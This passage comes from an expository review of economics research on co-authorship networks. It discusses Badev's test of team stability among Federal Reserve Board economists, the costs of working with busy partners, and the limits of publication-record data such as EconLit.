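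Hsieh and colleagues leave the questions of which researchers matter most to others' output and how funders should divide their money to later work. In an earlier version of the study, Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that funding schemes are poorly designed to exploit the benefits researchers bring to their co-authors, because the schemes ignore data on co-authorship. The 1996 model represents these benefits only through synergy.

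### Are observed teams stable?

Some economists assume that real collaborations are stable and use this to infer what researchers want. In *Collaborative Production in Science*, Anderson and Richards-Shubik (2022) used a model of strategic network formation to study how economists choose their co-authors and projects. Their method relies on the idea behind pairwise stability and usually gives a range for preferences rather than a single value. Because it assumes stability, it can't test whether real teams are stable.

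*Team Stability* (Badev, 2026) tests a form of stability with data on 449 economists at the US Federal Reserve Board and the 1,918 papers they wrote between 2007 and 2019. In its model, an economist can join a team only if every member would then still rather stay than leave or write a paper alone instead. A newcomer may make existing members worse off, as long as they would still rather stay.

Badev lets teams break this rule but estimates how much less likely that makes them. Each member who would rather be elsewhere lowers the probability of an outcome by about 29%, with a 90% interval of 23% to 35%. Badev then re-estimated the model without the rule. That version predicted 569 such unwilling memberships, against an estimated 451 in the actual teams. The model with the rule predicted 406, against an estimated 409. This close match is partly expected, because Badev estimated the strength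 of the rule from the number of unwilling memberships. On other features of the data, such as team sizes and output, the model without the rule did slightly better, matching 38 of 42 statistics, against 34 for the model with it.

This is modest evidence that consent shapes real teams, as the co-author model assumes. Some of the clearest exceptions are large teams of newly hired economists, which Badev suspects managers put together.

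The study provides little evidence about over-connection. In Badev's model, as in the 1996 one, an economist can join a new team without the consent of co-authors on other projects. The theory includes a cost of having partners with many other collaborators, but Badev set that cost to zero in the estimation. The data also leave out co-authors who work outside the Board, although 71% of the papers with a single Board author have at least one such co-author. An economist who appears in the data to work alone may therefore have several busy partners.

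Badev's model predicts that when policy work at the Board becomes heavier, economists write 24% fewer papers alone but take part in 22% more team projects. The estimated change in their overall participation ranges from a fall of 17% to a rise of 6%. People who are short of time may turn to co-authors to share the work, a motive that the 1996 model lacks. The evidence covers only thirteen years, and Badev measures workload indirectly, by the complexity of the language in staff briefings to the Fed's policy committee. Without adjustments for changes in staff and past collaborations, heavier workloads are associated with less teamwork.

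### What publication records cannot settle

Ductor notes that able researchers tend to work with each other and to have many projects, so a busy partner is often a good one. This makes the harm from busy partners look smaller than it is, and might explain why Ductor found no harm without the instrument. Researchers who share a topic also form clusters, whether or not anyone considers how busy the others are. Only a method that removes lasting similarity, like that of Dano and colleagues, can separate clustering due to similarity from clustering due to concern about busy partners. Theirs used just 555 informative groups from a sample of 56,156 authors.

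Papers with three or more authors cause a different problem. In a database, three links among three people may come from a single paper, which looks like a small clique even though it is only one project for each author. From 1970 to 1999, 77% of the joint papers in EconLit had two authors and 19% had three, so two-person links described economics reasonably well, but they describe it less well as teams grow. Before 1999, EconLit did not name authors when a paper had more than three, so Goyal and colleagues could not include those papers. A check on part of the data suggested that this made little difference.

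Adding up authors' measured gains can also overstate the gain to economics. Ductor's measure depends on journal quality, and the best journals have limited space, so an economist who gets a paper into one of them may displace somebody else's. Hsieh and colleagues cite Kuld and O'Hagan (2018), who argue that a paper counts for almost as much on a CV when it has more authors. If so, each co-author gets nearly full credit, as in the 1996 model, and has a reason to add names to papers even if total output does not rise. The share of EconLit papers with more than one author rose from 24.7% in the 1970s to 62.7% in 2011. Fuller credit, cheaper communication and growing specialisation could each explain some of that increase.

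Databases don't record which projects people turned down or how much time they spent on each project. A test of the harm to existing partners would need a change in a researcher's workload that had nothing to do with their ability or ideas. Unexpected deaths are one possibility, and economists already use them to study collaboration. *Networks And Productivity* reports that Oettl (2012) found that when a particularly helpful scientist died, the scientist's co-authors kept publishing as much as before, but the quality of their work fell.

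The co-author model makes a different prediction about people one step further away. If B works with both A and C, and C dies, B has more time for A, whose payoff in the three-agent example would rise from 2 to 3. A researcher could look for such gains in the publication records of the dead scientist's co-authors' co-authors. But B might also lose ideas and skills that C had supplied, which could leave A worse off. Even a clear gain for A would show only that dilution exists. To judge whether B and C should have worked together, the researcher would also need to know what their project was worth.
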